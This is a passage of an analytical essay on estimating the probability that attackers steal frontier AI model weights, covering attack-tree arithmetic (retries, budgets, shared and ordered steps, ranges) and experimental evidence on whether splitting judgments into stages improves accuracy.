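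Trying again helps only if the outcome can differ from one try to the next. If 0.3 is the probability that the company's systems contain a particular software flaw, a hundred tries will do no better than one when the flaw isn't there. Real stages are usually a mixture, since some things change between tries (such as which employee receives the message) and others don't. One success can also make later tries easier, because a defence that an attacker has broken may stay broken.

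Most attack-tree calculations assume the attacker tries each step only once. *QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) presents software that lets an analyst add a "reset", which makes a step available again, but its own probability calculation leaves resets out, so the analyst has to export the tree to other programs to analyse them. For a hand calculation, the simplest solution is to define a stage's probability as the chance that the attacker gets through it at some point before the operation ends. The expert's estimate then includes retries, and the chain rule still applies.

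### What the attacker spends

A stage's probability of success also depends on how much the attacker invests in it. A team that spends a year and several million dollars to get past one control will usually have a better chance than a team that spends a week. An analyst can therefore give each stage a curve of success probability against investment instead of a fixed number. The strength of the control determines the curve, and the attacker chooses a point on it. The attacker's skill can be a separate input, because an attacker can choose how much to spend but can't choose to become more skilled in the middle of an operation.

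For two stages that must both succeed, a rational attacker divides the budget so that the product of the two probabilities is as large as possible. Take an OC4 operation with $10 million and two difficult stages, and suppose that success depends on spending as follows:

| Spent on the stage | Privilege escalation | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $5 million | 0.7 | 0.3 |
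| $8 million | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Splitting the $10 million evenly between escalation and exfiltration gives 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Spending $8 million on escalation and $2 million on exfiltration gives 0.08, and the reverse gives 0.30, so the attacker should put most of the money into exfiltration. Suppose two experts each rate one stage, and each imagines the attacker spending $8 million on it. Their estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 multiply to 0.48, but that operation would cost $16 million, which exceeds the budget. This error is easy to make with RAND's classes because each class has one budget for the whole operation, and an expert rating one stage may assume that all of it is available for that stage.

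This correction lowers the rating, unlike the correction for shared weaknesses, which raises it. It matters less when one investment serves several stages, as a state's existing tools may.

### Combining scores instead of probabilities

Many experts would rather choose a word or a score than state a probability, but an analyst can't multiply "likely" by "unlikely". Multiplying scores doesn't work either, because a 4 on RAND's scale doesn't mean twice the probability of a 2. Instead, analysts usually give an AND node the rating of its hardest part and an OR node the rating of its easiest part. Some security standards use a version of this rule.

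The rule is right for the skill that an attack requires. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues calculate required skill by taking the highest requirement among the parts of an AND node and the lowest among those of an OR node. An attacker skilled enough for the hardest step is skilled enough for the others. The rule doesn't work for the chance of success, because an attacker who is capable of every step can still fail at any of them.

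*Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) applies the rule to likelihoods. It correctly notes that a chain of attack steps can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, because every step must succeed. It then sets the chain's likelihood equal to that of the least likely step, which treats an upper limit as an estimate. The chain's actual likelihood equals that limit only if every other step is certain to succeed whenever the least likely one does.

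The difference can be large. The previous section's route has four stages at 0.7 each, so the product is 0.24, but the rule gives 0.7, or "likely". On RAND's scale, the rule rates the route a 4 when it should be a 2. The rule overrates any route whose four probabilities all lie within the band for a 4, which runs from 0.6 to 0.8. The product then lies between 0.13 and 0.41, so the correct rating is a 1, a 2 or just possibly a 3. The rule also takes no account of additional layers of defence. A fifth stage at 0.7 would lower the product to 0.17, but a company that had paid for that layer would see no improvement in its rating.

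For alternative routes, the rule errs in the opposite direction and gives a rating that is too low. If three independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, each scores 1, and the rule gives the set a 1 too. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.271, which falls in the band for a 2. The boundary between 1 and 2 is the one that matters most for RAND's security levels.

The rule works when experts will give only words, not numbers, and it comes close to the truth when one stage is much harder than the rest. Stages of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.08, not far from the 0.1 of the hardest. For a single route, the rule also errs on the side of caution, provided that the stage ratings are right. But a rater who has probability bands, as RAND's users do, can do better by converting each score to its band, multiplying the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and converting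 the result back to a score. This method still requires scores that measure conditional probabilities, which RAND's scores don't do reliably.

### Steps that count in more than one place

A single action can help an attacker at several points. For example, stealing one administrator's password might give access to both the network and the storage. If an attack tree shows this action in two places, the analyst may count it twice.

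Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, which cost 3, 2 and 4. The attacker needs either *a* or *b*, and also either *b* or *c*. The usual calculation takes the cheaper option in each pair, which is *b* both times, and adds 2 and 2 to get 4. The true cost is 2, because the attacker only has to do *b* once.

The usual calculation also gets probabilities wrong. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and succeed with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.6. The usual calculation gives a 0.145 chance that *a* or *b* succeeds and a 0.62 chance that *b* or *c* succeeds, then multiplies them to get 0.09. The correct calculation starts with *b*. If *b* succeeds, which has a probability of 0.05, the attacker needs nothing else. If it fails, the attacker needs both *a* and *c*, which has a probability of 0.06. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 0.107.

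A binary decision diagram applies this method to a tree of any size. The analyst puts the basic actions in a fixed order and asks whether each one succeeds. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict on the whole attack. No action comes up more than once on any path, so none is counted twice. Merging branches that have the same remaining questions keeps the diagram smaller. To find the total probability, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in success and adds the results. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extend the approach from probability to cost, time and many other measures. They prove that no method can be fast for every tree with shared steps unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of actions. But a tree for weight theft with a dozen or two basic steps should cause no difficulty.

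The analyst can often avoid the problem by redrawing the tree. The earlier example has three ways in and one set of controls on outgoing data. Drawing three complete routes counts exfiltration three times and wrongly gives 0.271. Drawing the three ways in under one OR node, followed by a single exfiltration stage, gives the correct 0.175 without a special algorithm. This works only if the shared stage is equally hard whichever way the attacker came in. Required skill needs no correction, because counting the same requirement twice doesn't change which requirement is highest.

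### Steps that must come in order

An ordinary AND node doesn't specify an order. When order matters, analysts use a sequential AND, usually written SAND, whose parts must succeed from left to right. The product of the probabilities is the same with either node, because the conditional estimates already account for the order, but the total time can differ greatly. If four stages take three, two, four and one weeks, an attacker needs four weeks to do them all at once and ten to do them in sequence. RAND gives an OC2 operation several weeks, so a route within a lone professional's technical ability may still take too long.

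Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues combine stage times using a different rule for each type of node. They take the time of the fastest alternative at an OR node, the slowest part at an AND node, and the sum of the parts at a SAND node. Their fast method for ordered steps works as long as no step appears in two places in the tree. They left trees with both ordered and shared steps as an open problem.

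An attacker can sometimes choose the order of the steps. In *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson model an attacker who fixes an order in advance, skips any step that can no longer affect the result, and stops once the result is certain. In their example, the attacker needs an encrypted file and its password. If bribing an administrator produces the file, the attacker doesn't need to steal the backup as well, and if the attempt to get the password fails, the attacker can stop. They prove that such an attacker does at least as well as one who carries out every step, and strictly better if every step has a cost. The gain comes entirely from avoided expenses and penalties, and the probability of success is the same in every order.

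That last result assumes that a failed step doesn't end the operation. Suppose an attacker has two alternatives, each with a 0.5 chance of success. Failing at the noisy one leads to detection half the time, which ends the operation, and failing at the quiet one never does. Trying the quiet one first gives a 0.75 chance that one of them works, and trying the noisy one first gives 0.625. A rater who expects defenders to react to failures therefore also has to consider the order, and should probably assume that a competent attacker tries the quieter options first.

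### Ranges in place of single values

Few experts believe that the chance of exfiltration is exactly 0.4, so they may be more comfortable giving a range. The rules above also work with ranges. Raising the probability of any stage never lowers the probability of the route, so the analyst can find the route's lower limit by working through the tree with all the low values, and its upper limit by repeating this with all the high ones. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that this method gives correct limits for a broad group of measures.

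Suppose the expert in the first example gives ranges of 0.7 to 0.9, 0.6 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.6 around the original four values. The low ends multiply to 0.025 and the high ends to 0.30. The single value of 0.112 doesn't show this twelvefold range, which runs from well inside RAND's lowest band to the middle of the next.

Reaching either of these extremes requires all four estimates to be wrong in the same direction. The next section discusses how much random errors in separate estimates cancel out, but some errors clearly won't. An expert who underestimates a state's abilities will tend to do so at every stage, which makes the extremes more plausible than they seem.

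Several methods attach a confidence level to the range. In Jürgenson and Willemson's paper on estimated values, an expert can state, for example, 90 per cent confidence that a value lies in a certain interval. They treat each interval as part of a normal distribution (a bell curve), combine the distributions through the tree and convert the result back to an interval. They apply this to costs, probabilities of success and the attacker's chance of being caught after a successful or a failed attempt. They use the bell curve for convenience and don't claim that real values follow it. It fits small probabilities badly because it is symmetrical, whereas the range in the example extends much further above 0.112 than below it. The calculation can also produce probabilities below 0 or above 1, in which case Jürgenson and Willemson suggest lowering the confidence level or trimming the interval.

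*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) uses fuzzy numbers, which give each possible value a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1 instead of setting a range with sharp limits. The paper identifies accurate input values as a key bottleneck in quantitative security analysis and gives a method for combining fuzzy values from the bottom of an attack tree to the top, but only for trees without shared steps.

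Dorfhuber and colleagues get a stronger result, but they require a maximum error for each input and the probability that the true value lies within it. Their software then calculates the same two figures for the whole tree. The confidence in a result is usually lower than the confidence in any one input. If four ranges each contain the true value with probability 0.95, the probability that all four do is only guaranteed to be at least 0.80. The software can derive the error limits from data, such as repeated measurements or figures from past years, which suits one of their examples, the failure rate of a security camera. No such data exist for weight theft, so for most stages the ranges will have to come from the same experts as the estimates.

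## Does splitting a judgment make it more accurate?

Experiments since the 1970s have had mixed results. Splitting a question into parts helped most when people knew almost nothing about the quantity and their direct estimates were often wrong by a factor of ten or more. On easier questions, it often made no difference and sometimes made the answers worse. Most participants were students answering questions with known answers, and few experiments involved a chain of conditional probabilities, so only some of the findings apply to weight theft.

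### Estimates of quantities

For *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 Wharton School students three or five problems each. In every class, about half the students answered the problems directly. The others estimated parts of each answer, which were then combined by simple arithmetic into an overall estimate.

One problem was to estimate how many students had dropped out of American high schools in 1969. The split version required estimates of the US population, the percentage of people in education, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out. Of the five problems, this one is closest to a route with several stages, because each percentage applies only to the people counted in the previous estimate.

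The researchers measured error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. The table gives the median ratio for each group of students, with the direct version first and the split version second. The problems run from easiest to hardest, as six students had ranked them beforehand.

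| Problem | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | not asked | 1.3, 1.3 | 1.4, 1.2 |
| High school dropouts | 5.3, 2.2 | 5.4, 2.3 | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 21.1, 2.1 | 10.2, 7.0 | 5.1, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 103.2, 2.1 | 18.0, 7.4 | 9.0, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | not asked | 831.3, 147.8 | 351.0, 184.7 |

Splitting was significantly more accurate in nine of the 13 comparisons and less accurate in only one. It also prevented many very large errors. On the tobacco problem, 64 per cent of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of split answers. Cash prizes for the best answers made no evident difference.

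Splitting would probably help less in a serious rating exercise than it did in this experiment. The students had about 15 minutes for the whole set of problems. Those given the direct version were free to do their own calculations, but few wrote any down, so the experiment compared a worked estimate with something close to a guess. The researchers had also chosen parts about which people had fairly good general information. When 11 students had to choose their own parts for two problems, they did worse on both than 11 who were given ready-made parts, though the differences were not significant. Even with splitting, the typical estimate for the hardest problem was wrong by a factor of about 150 or more.

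In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tried to find out when splitting works. They suspected that it helps mainly by letting people avoid estimating very large, unfamiliar numbers. People handle such numbers so badly that when the 1975 article misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, later papers repeated the figure without questioning it. They began with data from a 1988 study. On six problems with very large answers, where estimators disagreed widely, splitting cut the median error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers and little disagreement, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

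They then ran a new experiment with 280 people recruited through advertisements in a university newspaper, who made 1,078 estimates in total. The errors are again ratios, this time averaged across participants with the geometric mean so that a few very large errors do not dominate the average.

| Quantity | True value | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
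| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
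| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, although only three of the improvements were individually statistically significant. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for the large quantities as about 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one ratio by the other instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

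The size of the number can't be the whole explanation. Direct answers on bank failures were wrong by a factor of ten, which left room for improvement, but the split answers were nearly twice as bad. It seems to matter more whether the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and whether their errors offset one another. The question about the wheat harvest met both conditions, but the one about Argentine immigrants met neither, because participants disagreed about each part as much as about the whole and their errors were not independent. The median estimate of one part, the population of the United States, was wrong by a factor of two.

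MacGregor and Armstrong also asked participants how likely their estimates were to fall within 10 per cent of the truth. People who answered directly expected to be that close 38.9 per cent of the time but succeeded 10.9 per cent of the time. Those who split the problem expected 32.6 per cent and achieved 9.0 per cent. Splitting slightly narrowed the gap between confidence and performance, but only because it made people less confident while their estimates were right no more often.

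Rating weight theft may involve very small numbers, which none of these problems tested. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to make the opposite mistake with small numbers and guess too high. If splitting also corrects that mistake, it should help most with routes that have a tiny chance of success. A direct rating of 10 per cent is 100 times too high for a route whose real chance is one in a thousand. For a route with an even chance, a rating can be at most twice the real chance, so splitting has much less to correct.

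### Estimates of probabilities

In *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, Burns and Pearl (1980) created their own set of true probabilities by having 107 engineering undergraduates answer 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they had blue eyes and whether their mother did. They then asked 58 graduate students to estimate what proportion of the undergraduates had given particular answers, and paid them according to their accuracy.

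The questions covered 12 pairs of a plausible cause and effect, such as having a blue-eyed mother and having blue eyes. Each graduate student reasoned from the cause for half of the pairs and from the effect for the other half. For the blue-eyes pair, students reasoning from the cause estimated the proportion of undergraduates with a blue-eyed mother, then the proportion with blue eyes among those undergraduates and among the rest. Students reasoning from the effect estimated the proportion of undergraduates with blue eyes, then the proportion with a blue-eyed mother among those undergraduates and among the rest. The rules of probability let Burns and Pearl calculate each set of three proportions from the other, so they could compare people's direct estimate of a proportion with the figure calculated from other people's estimates of its parts.

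The two were about equally accurate. Only nine of the comparisons showed a significant difference, and the calculated figure was better in five of them. Burns and Pearl had expected reasoning from cause to effect to be more accurate, but the results did not clearly show this. They warned that forcing a judgment into parts may make it worse if doing so sacrifices simplicity.

Their experiment only partly tests the stage-based method, because it mostly concerned reversing the direction of a conditional probability. Burns and Pearl call that "inversion" and distinguish it from "cascading", which means linking a series of local judgments, as a rater does with the stages of a route. For cascading, they cite two 1973 experiments by Gettys and colleagues. In one, about students' heights, scores, gender and subjects, direct judgments were almost as accurate as calculated ones. In the other, a version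 of the textbook urn problem, calculation did better. Calculation suits an urn problem better than an intrusion because the urn problem has known rules.

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher got a clearer result in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either with a direct probability or by way of a related event. In the simplest version of the second method, a person who wants the probability of A picks a related event B and estimates three things: how likely B is, how likely A is if B is true, and how likely A is if B is false. The combined estimate is then:

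P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

The students answered the questionnaire more than once, so the researchers could also see how much the answers changed. The combined estimates changed less and were more accurate. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute the gain to less random error and fewer overly extreme probabilities.

This experiment is good evidence for splitting a probability into cases, but its formula takes a weighted average, whereas the formula for a route multiplies stages. Averaging cancels some of the random error. If B has a known probability of one half, and each of the two conditional estimates is typically off by 0.10 in a random direction, their average is typically off by 0.07. Multiplying stages doesn't cancel errors this way, since overstating any stage by a quarter overstates the whole route by a quarter. The experiment therefore supports rating a route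 separately for weak and strong defences and averaging the results, as in the example of the two kinds of target, more than it supports multiplying four stages.

### Estimates of whole distributions

In two 1993 studies, people gave more than a single number for each estimate, and the studies reached different conclusions. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, had people describe their uncertainty about almanac quantities by giving five points of a probability distribution, such as the value that the true figure had only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. Some participants described the quantity directly, others described parts that the researchers had chosen, and a third group chose both the parts and how to combine them.

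Splitting did not significantly improve the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the distributions, regardless of who had chosen the parts. It did change the direction of the errors. Direct estimates were usually too low, and many true values fell above the 99th percentile of the estimated distributions. Split estimates were usually too high, and many true values fell below the 1st percentile.

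In the other study, Hora, Dodd and Hora found that splitting did improve calibration. MacGregor and Armstrong report that splitting also gave more accurate estimates there for three quantities with true values of at least eight digits, such as the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. They regard this as consistent with their own finding about large numbers. The choice of questions could therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies, because estimates of large, obscure quantities contain more error for splitting to correct.

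Another possible reason is that calibration depends on the width of a distribution as well as its centre. People often give ranges that are too narrow. Stating a range for every part may lead them to a wider range for the whole, which would improve calibration even if the middle estimate were no better. In the experiment by Henrion and colleagues, the centre may have moved too far the other way and cancelled any such benefit.

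The method of combining the parts may matter too. Suppose an analyst combines estimates of four parts into a range meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, assuming that the errors in the parts are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the range will contain the true value only about 70 per cent of the time (on the model below). Two teams with equally good estimates of the parts could therefore report different calibration because they combined those estimates differently.

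People may find the parts easier to estimate without becoming more accurate. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants in the experiment by Henrion and colleagues said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, and the researchers even gave them the population of the United States, but their estimates did not improve. So if a panel of security experts feels more comfortable rating stages, that does not show that its ratings are better.

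### How random errors combine

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer published a theory of these errors in 1988 in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*. They treat an expert's answer as a measurement with some random error, like a reading from a bathroom scale. They derive the combined estimate's random error from the characteristics of the component estimates, then express the benefit of splitting as the percentage change in error compared with a direct answer.

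The theory deals with reliability, meaning how consistently an expert would give the same answer if asked again. Reliable answers can still be wrong, such as when an expert always pictures the wrong kind of attacker.

A simple case shows what splitting has to achieve. Taking logarithms turns the product of the stage probabilities into a sum, so the errors add up. Suppose there are *k* stages, each estimate has a typical random error of *s* on the natural log scale, and the errors are independent. The variances add, and the typical error of the product is:

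s × √k

If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the errors partly move together and the typical error is larger:

s × √(k × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

An *s* of 0.3 means that a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.35. A stage with a true chance of 0.4 would typically receive a rating between 0.30 and 0.54. With that *s*, the error for the whole route is as follows, with the equivalent factor in brackets:

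| Stages | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 (1.5 times) | 0.52 (1.7 times) | 0.60 (1.8 times) |
| 4 | 0.60 (1.8 times) | 0.95 (2.6 times) | 1.20 (3.3 times) |
| 6 | 0.73 (2.1 times) | 1.37 (4.0 times) | 1.80 (6.0 times) |

For a four-stage route with a true 11 per cent chance of success, the rating would typically fall between 6 and 20 per cent if the errors in the stage estimates were independent. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would widen to between 4 and 29 per cent.

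Splitting is worthwhile only if the expert's error in rating the whole route directly is larger than the figure in the table. With four stages and independent errors, each stage estimate must have less than half the error of the direct estimate. If the stage errors have a correlation of 0.5, each must have less than a third. So it isn't enough for a storage specialist to be slightly better at rating access to storage than at rating the complete theft.

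Correlated errors are likely when one person rates every stage, because the same picture of the attacker and the company influences all the answers. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two parts are each estimated 20 per cent too high, so their product is 44 per cent too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also identifies correlated errors as a particular weakness of multiplication.

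The formula also shows how much the errors cancel. The earlier range of 0.025 to 0.30 for the route rated at 0.112 assumed that all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the analyst can square each stage's deviation on the log scale, add the squares and take the square root. The range then narrows to roughly 0.05 to 0.20, which is about fourfold instead of twelvefold.

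In practice the errors won't be equal. Rating an easy stage at 0.9 when its true chance is 0.8 is an error of 0.12 on the log scale, while rating a hard stage at 0.02 when its true chance is 0.1 is an error of 1.6. Suppose three stages have typical errors of 0.1 and the fourth, exfiltration, has 0.8. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the whole route is 0.82, hardly more than for exfiltration alone. A better estimate of initial access would barely improve that rating, so the panel would gain far more from one good test of exfiltration.

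Nobody can calculate *s*, or the direct error, for weight theft, because the true probabilities are unknown. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest instead having several people answer both versions, and keeping the direct version if its estimates have a smaller spread than those for the parts and the combined result. A panel can do this with little effort, but the comparison can't detect errors that the experts share.

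Four stage estimates also take more work than one overall rating. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an early version of a forum post on the subject, suggests that asking people to split a forecast simply makes them think longer. An experiment that gives one group more questions than the other can't separate the benefit of splitting from the benefit of extra thought. A fairer comparison would spend the same effort on direct ratings. Suppose a direct rating has a typical error of 0.8, and four stage estimates with independent errors combine to give a rating with an error of 0.60. The stage-based rating is more accurate than one direct rating. But averaging four experts' direct ratings on the log scale would reduce the error to 0.40 if their errors were independent, which is better than the stage-based rating, and to 0.63 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5,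 which is about the same.

### Ratings on several criteria

Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, compared overall ratings with totals of separate ratings. Participants evaluated colleges in the first two of three studies and job applicants in the third. For the holistic version, they gave each college one rating after considering all its characteristics. For the other, they rated each characteristic by itself. The researchers added up these ratings both with equal weights and with weights that reflected how important each participant considered each characteristic.

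In the two college studies, the combined ratings followed the four characteristics more closely than the holistic ratings did. They also agreed better with participants' choices between pairs of colleges, although in the second study this was true for a set of 10 colleges but not for a set of 60. In the study of job applicants, separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics. Participants in all three studies still preferred to give holistic ratings. Arkes and colleagues tested whether people prefer holistic ratings because they can slip in criteria that they shouldn't use.

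This is not strong support for rating weight theft by stage. A total built from ratings of four characteristics will almost inevitably follow those characteristics closely, so this measure favours the separate ratings from the start. The pair comparisons are a better test, but they measure whether people agree with their own preferences, since no college has a true score to check against.

Stage estimates are also multiplied, whereas the ratings of a college's features are added. Low fees can make up for poor teaching, and an error in one rating has a limited effect on the college's total. An attacker who breaks in easily but can't get the weights out gains nothing, and a tenfold error in the estimate for that stage changes the whole rating tenfold.

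The finding about preferences is more useful. Experts who say they prefer overall ratings may do so because these ratings leave room for considerations they'd find hard to defend. In security, these could include loyalty to a favourite product or a wish to avoid criticising a colleague's work. But they could also include sound experience that the form leaves out, and the experiments don't show which would be more common among specialists.

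### Forecasts of uncertain events

Forecasting is more like rating weight theft than answering almanac questions is, because forecasters can't look up the answer. Few forecasting studies have directly tested multiplied probabilities either. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a later version of the same forum post, finds hardly any evidence that multiplying conditional probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how little research the previous 25 years had produced. Only a few studies had compared split forecasts with holistic ones from a control group.

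The successes in that review mainly involve series of figures over time. In one study, people who separately estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part of a series made better forecasts than people who judged it as a whole. In another, separate estimates helped when several special events had disturbed the figures at once. These methods split one number into components that a forecaster can look for in past data, but weight theft has no such series. The review also cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or psychologically more complex than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out.

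Sports betting suggests that multiplying stage estimates works well when good data exist for every stage. One reader of the earlier post objected that betting already proves the method, since the sensible way to forecast a World Cup winner is to combine a team's chances in each match. A tournament does have the same structure as a route, because a team reaches the final only by winning the matches before it, but a bettor can estimate each match from many past results.

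*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) covers how opponents behave, so it is more relevant to an attacker's willingness to act than to the strength of a defence. Respondents first estimated directly the probability that an adversary in politics, products or sports would act in a certain way. They then worked through the question in parts, which the researchers recombined in four ways. The forecasts were graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. One of the four methods, labelled EUM, produced good scores less often than the direct forecasts did, even though respondents had already thought about each question before splitting it, which should if anything have helped the split forecasts. People who knew more about a question made better direct forecasts, so weak results for overall judgment among novices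 may not apply to specialists.

Some forecasting systems built from AI language models split questions without multiplying the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which one model is told to write between one and five sub-questions. Other forecasters answer these without knowing the main question, and their answers become additional input for an overall forecast, which is still a holistic judgment. If that forecast is accurate, the reason may be the research that the sub-questions prompted, so its accuracy would be weak evidence about the value of using the chain rule. A panel rating weight theft couldn't fully copy the procedure, because someone who estimates a conditional probability needs to know which stages are assumed to have succeeded.

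The forum post proposes a small experiment to supply the missing evidence. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, randomly assigned either to multiply probabilities or to forecast as they normally would. Together they could complete 70 forecasts in under six hours. Fixing the time would keep one method from looking better just because forecasters put more effort into it. However, 70 yes-or-no outcomes would probably reveal a difference in accuracy only if it were large, and the questions would have to include some unlikely events for the results to be relevant to difficult thefts.

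### From students to security experts

Security experts know far more about intrusions than the students knew about wheat or tobacco. In the experiments on quantities, splitting usually helped least where people's direct answers were already good. Burns and Pearl similarly argue that a decision maker who becomes familiar with a task may reach a point where overall judgments are better than judgments combined from parts. They compare this to playing the piano, where a pianist shouldn't think of a phrase as separate muscle movements.

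Security specialists get frequent feedback on parts of an intrusion, for example when hired testers try to deceive employees or escalate privileges. They get almost none on the complete theft of a frontier model's weights. Their experience is therefore more likely to have improved their judgment of individual stages than of the whole route. This inference rests on how such experts work rather than on an experiment, but it is probably the best reason to expect splitting to help them more than it helped students with questions of similar difficulty.

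Security panels can also assign each stage to a different specialist, whereas in most of these experiments the same person estimated every part. MacGregor and Armstrong mention giving different parts to different experts, or using known values for some parts, but did not test this. Using a different specialist for each stage should make the errors less correlated. In the four-stage example, reducing the correlation from 0.5 to zero would cut the typical error from 0.95 to 0.60. The improvement would be smaller if the specialists shared assumptions about the attacker.

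Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1972 study by Einhorn, who found that split judgments were better than overall judgments at predicting how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live. The title, *Expert measurement and mechanical combination*, suggests the same division of labour as in a stage-based rating, where people supply the estimates and a formula combines them. But Einhorn could check the predictions against how long past patients had lived.

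Known answers also help researchers improve their questions. Armstrong and colleagues could see that splitting had failed for the dropout problem in one group, and MacGregor and Armstrong could trace its failure on the Argentine immigrants question to particular parts. A panel on weight theft can't learn from outcomes in this way, so an unhelpful set of stages could stay in use for years.

Most of the split quantities could also be calculated exactly from their parts, which is not true of any route. The number of high school dropouts equals the population multiplied by the three percentages, so every error in the result comes from the estimates. For a route, the list of stages is a guess about how an attack would proceed. An intruder may skip a stage, find another way around it or fail at an obstacle that nobody listed, in which case even perfect estimates would give the wrong product.

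## Which way do the errors run when a route is split?

Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how likely a chain of events is when they judge it as a whole, which is a reason to split a route into stages. Critics of splitting argue that multiplying the separate stage estimates usually gives a result that is too low. Both can be right, because the direction of the error depends on how hard the stages are and which alternatives the raters list.

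### Why a detailed theft story seems likely

Under the conjunction rule, the chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance of either one. For example, "a spy befriends an engineer and steals the weights" can't be more likely than "a spy steals the weights", because the shorter description covers that theft and many others.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices supported her hypothesis that people judge the probability of a combination to be closer to the probabilities of its parts than it really is. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

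These two errors are likely to make a holistic rating of weight theft too high for a single route and too low for all the routes together. An attacker who must pass four stages, each with a 0.8 chance of success, succeeds 41 per cent of the time. So does an attacker who can try five independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance. A rater whose estimate stays too close to the chances for each stage or route will put the first attacker's overall chance well above 41 per cent and the second's well below it.

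People sometimes even judge a detailed story more probable than one part of it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and asked participants to rank eight statements about her by probability. In each of three groups, from undergraduates with no training in statistics to doctoral students in decision science, between 85 and 90 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". When 142 other students saw only those two statements, 85 per cent still chose the longer one.

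Expert knowledge did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91 per cent ranked a very untypical symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the untypical symptom alone. When asked whether they had taken the single symptom to be the patient's only one, 60 of the 62 who answered said they had not.

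The experiment closest to a security rating involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding the invasion as a cause more than tripled the estimate, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

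Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students ranked the likelihood of various things the police might discover about a secretive businessman once convicted of smuggling. Only 23 per cent ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict. That rose to 50 per cent when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive makes an act seem more probable when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind by itself.

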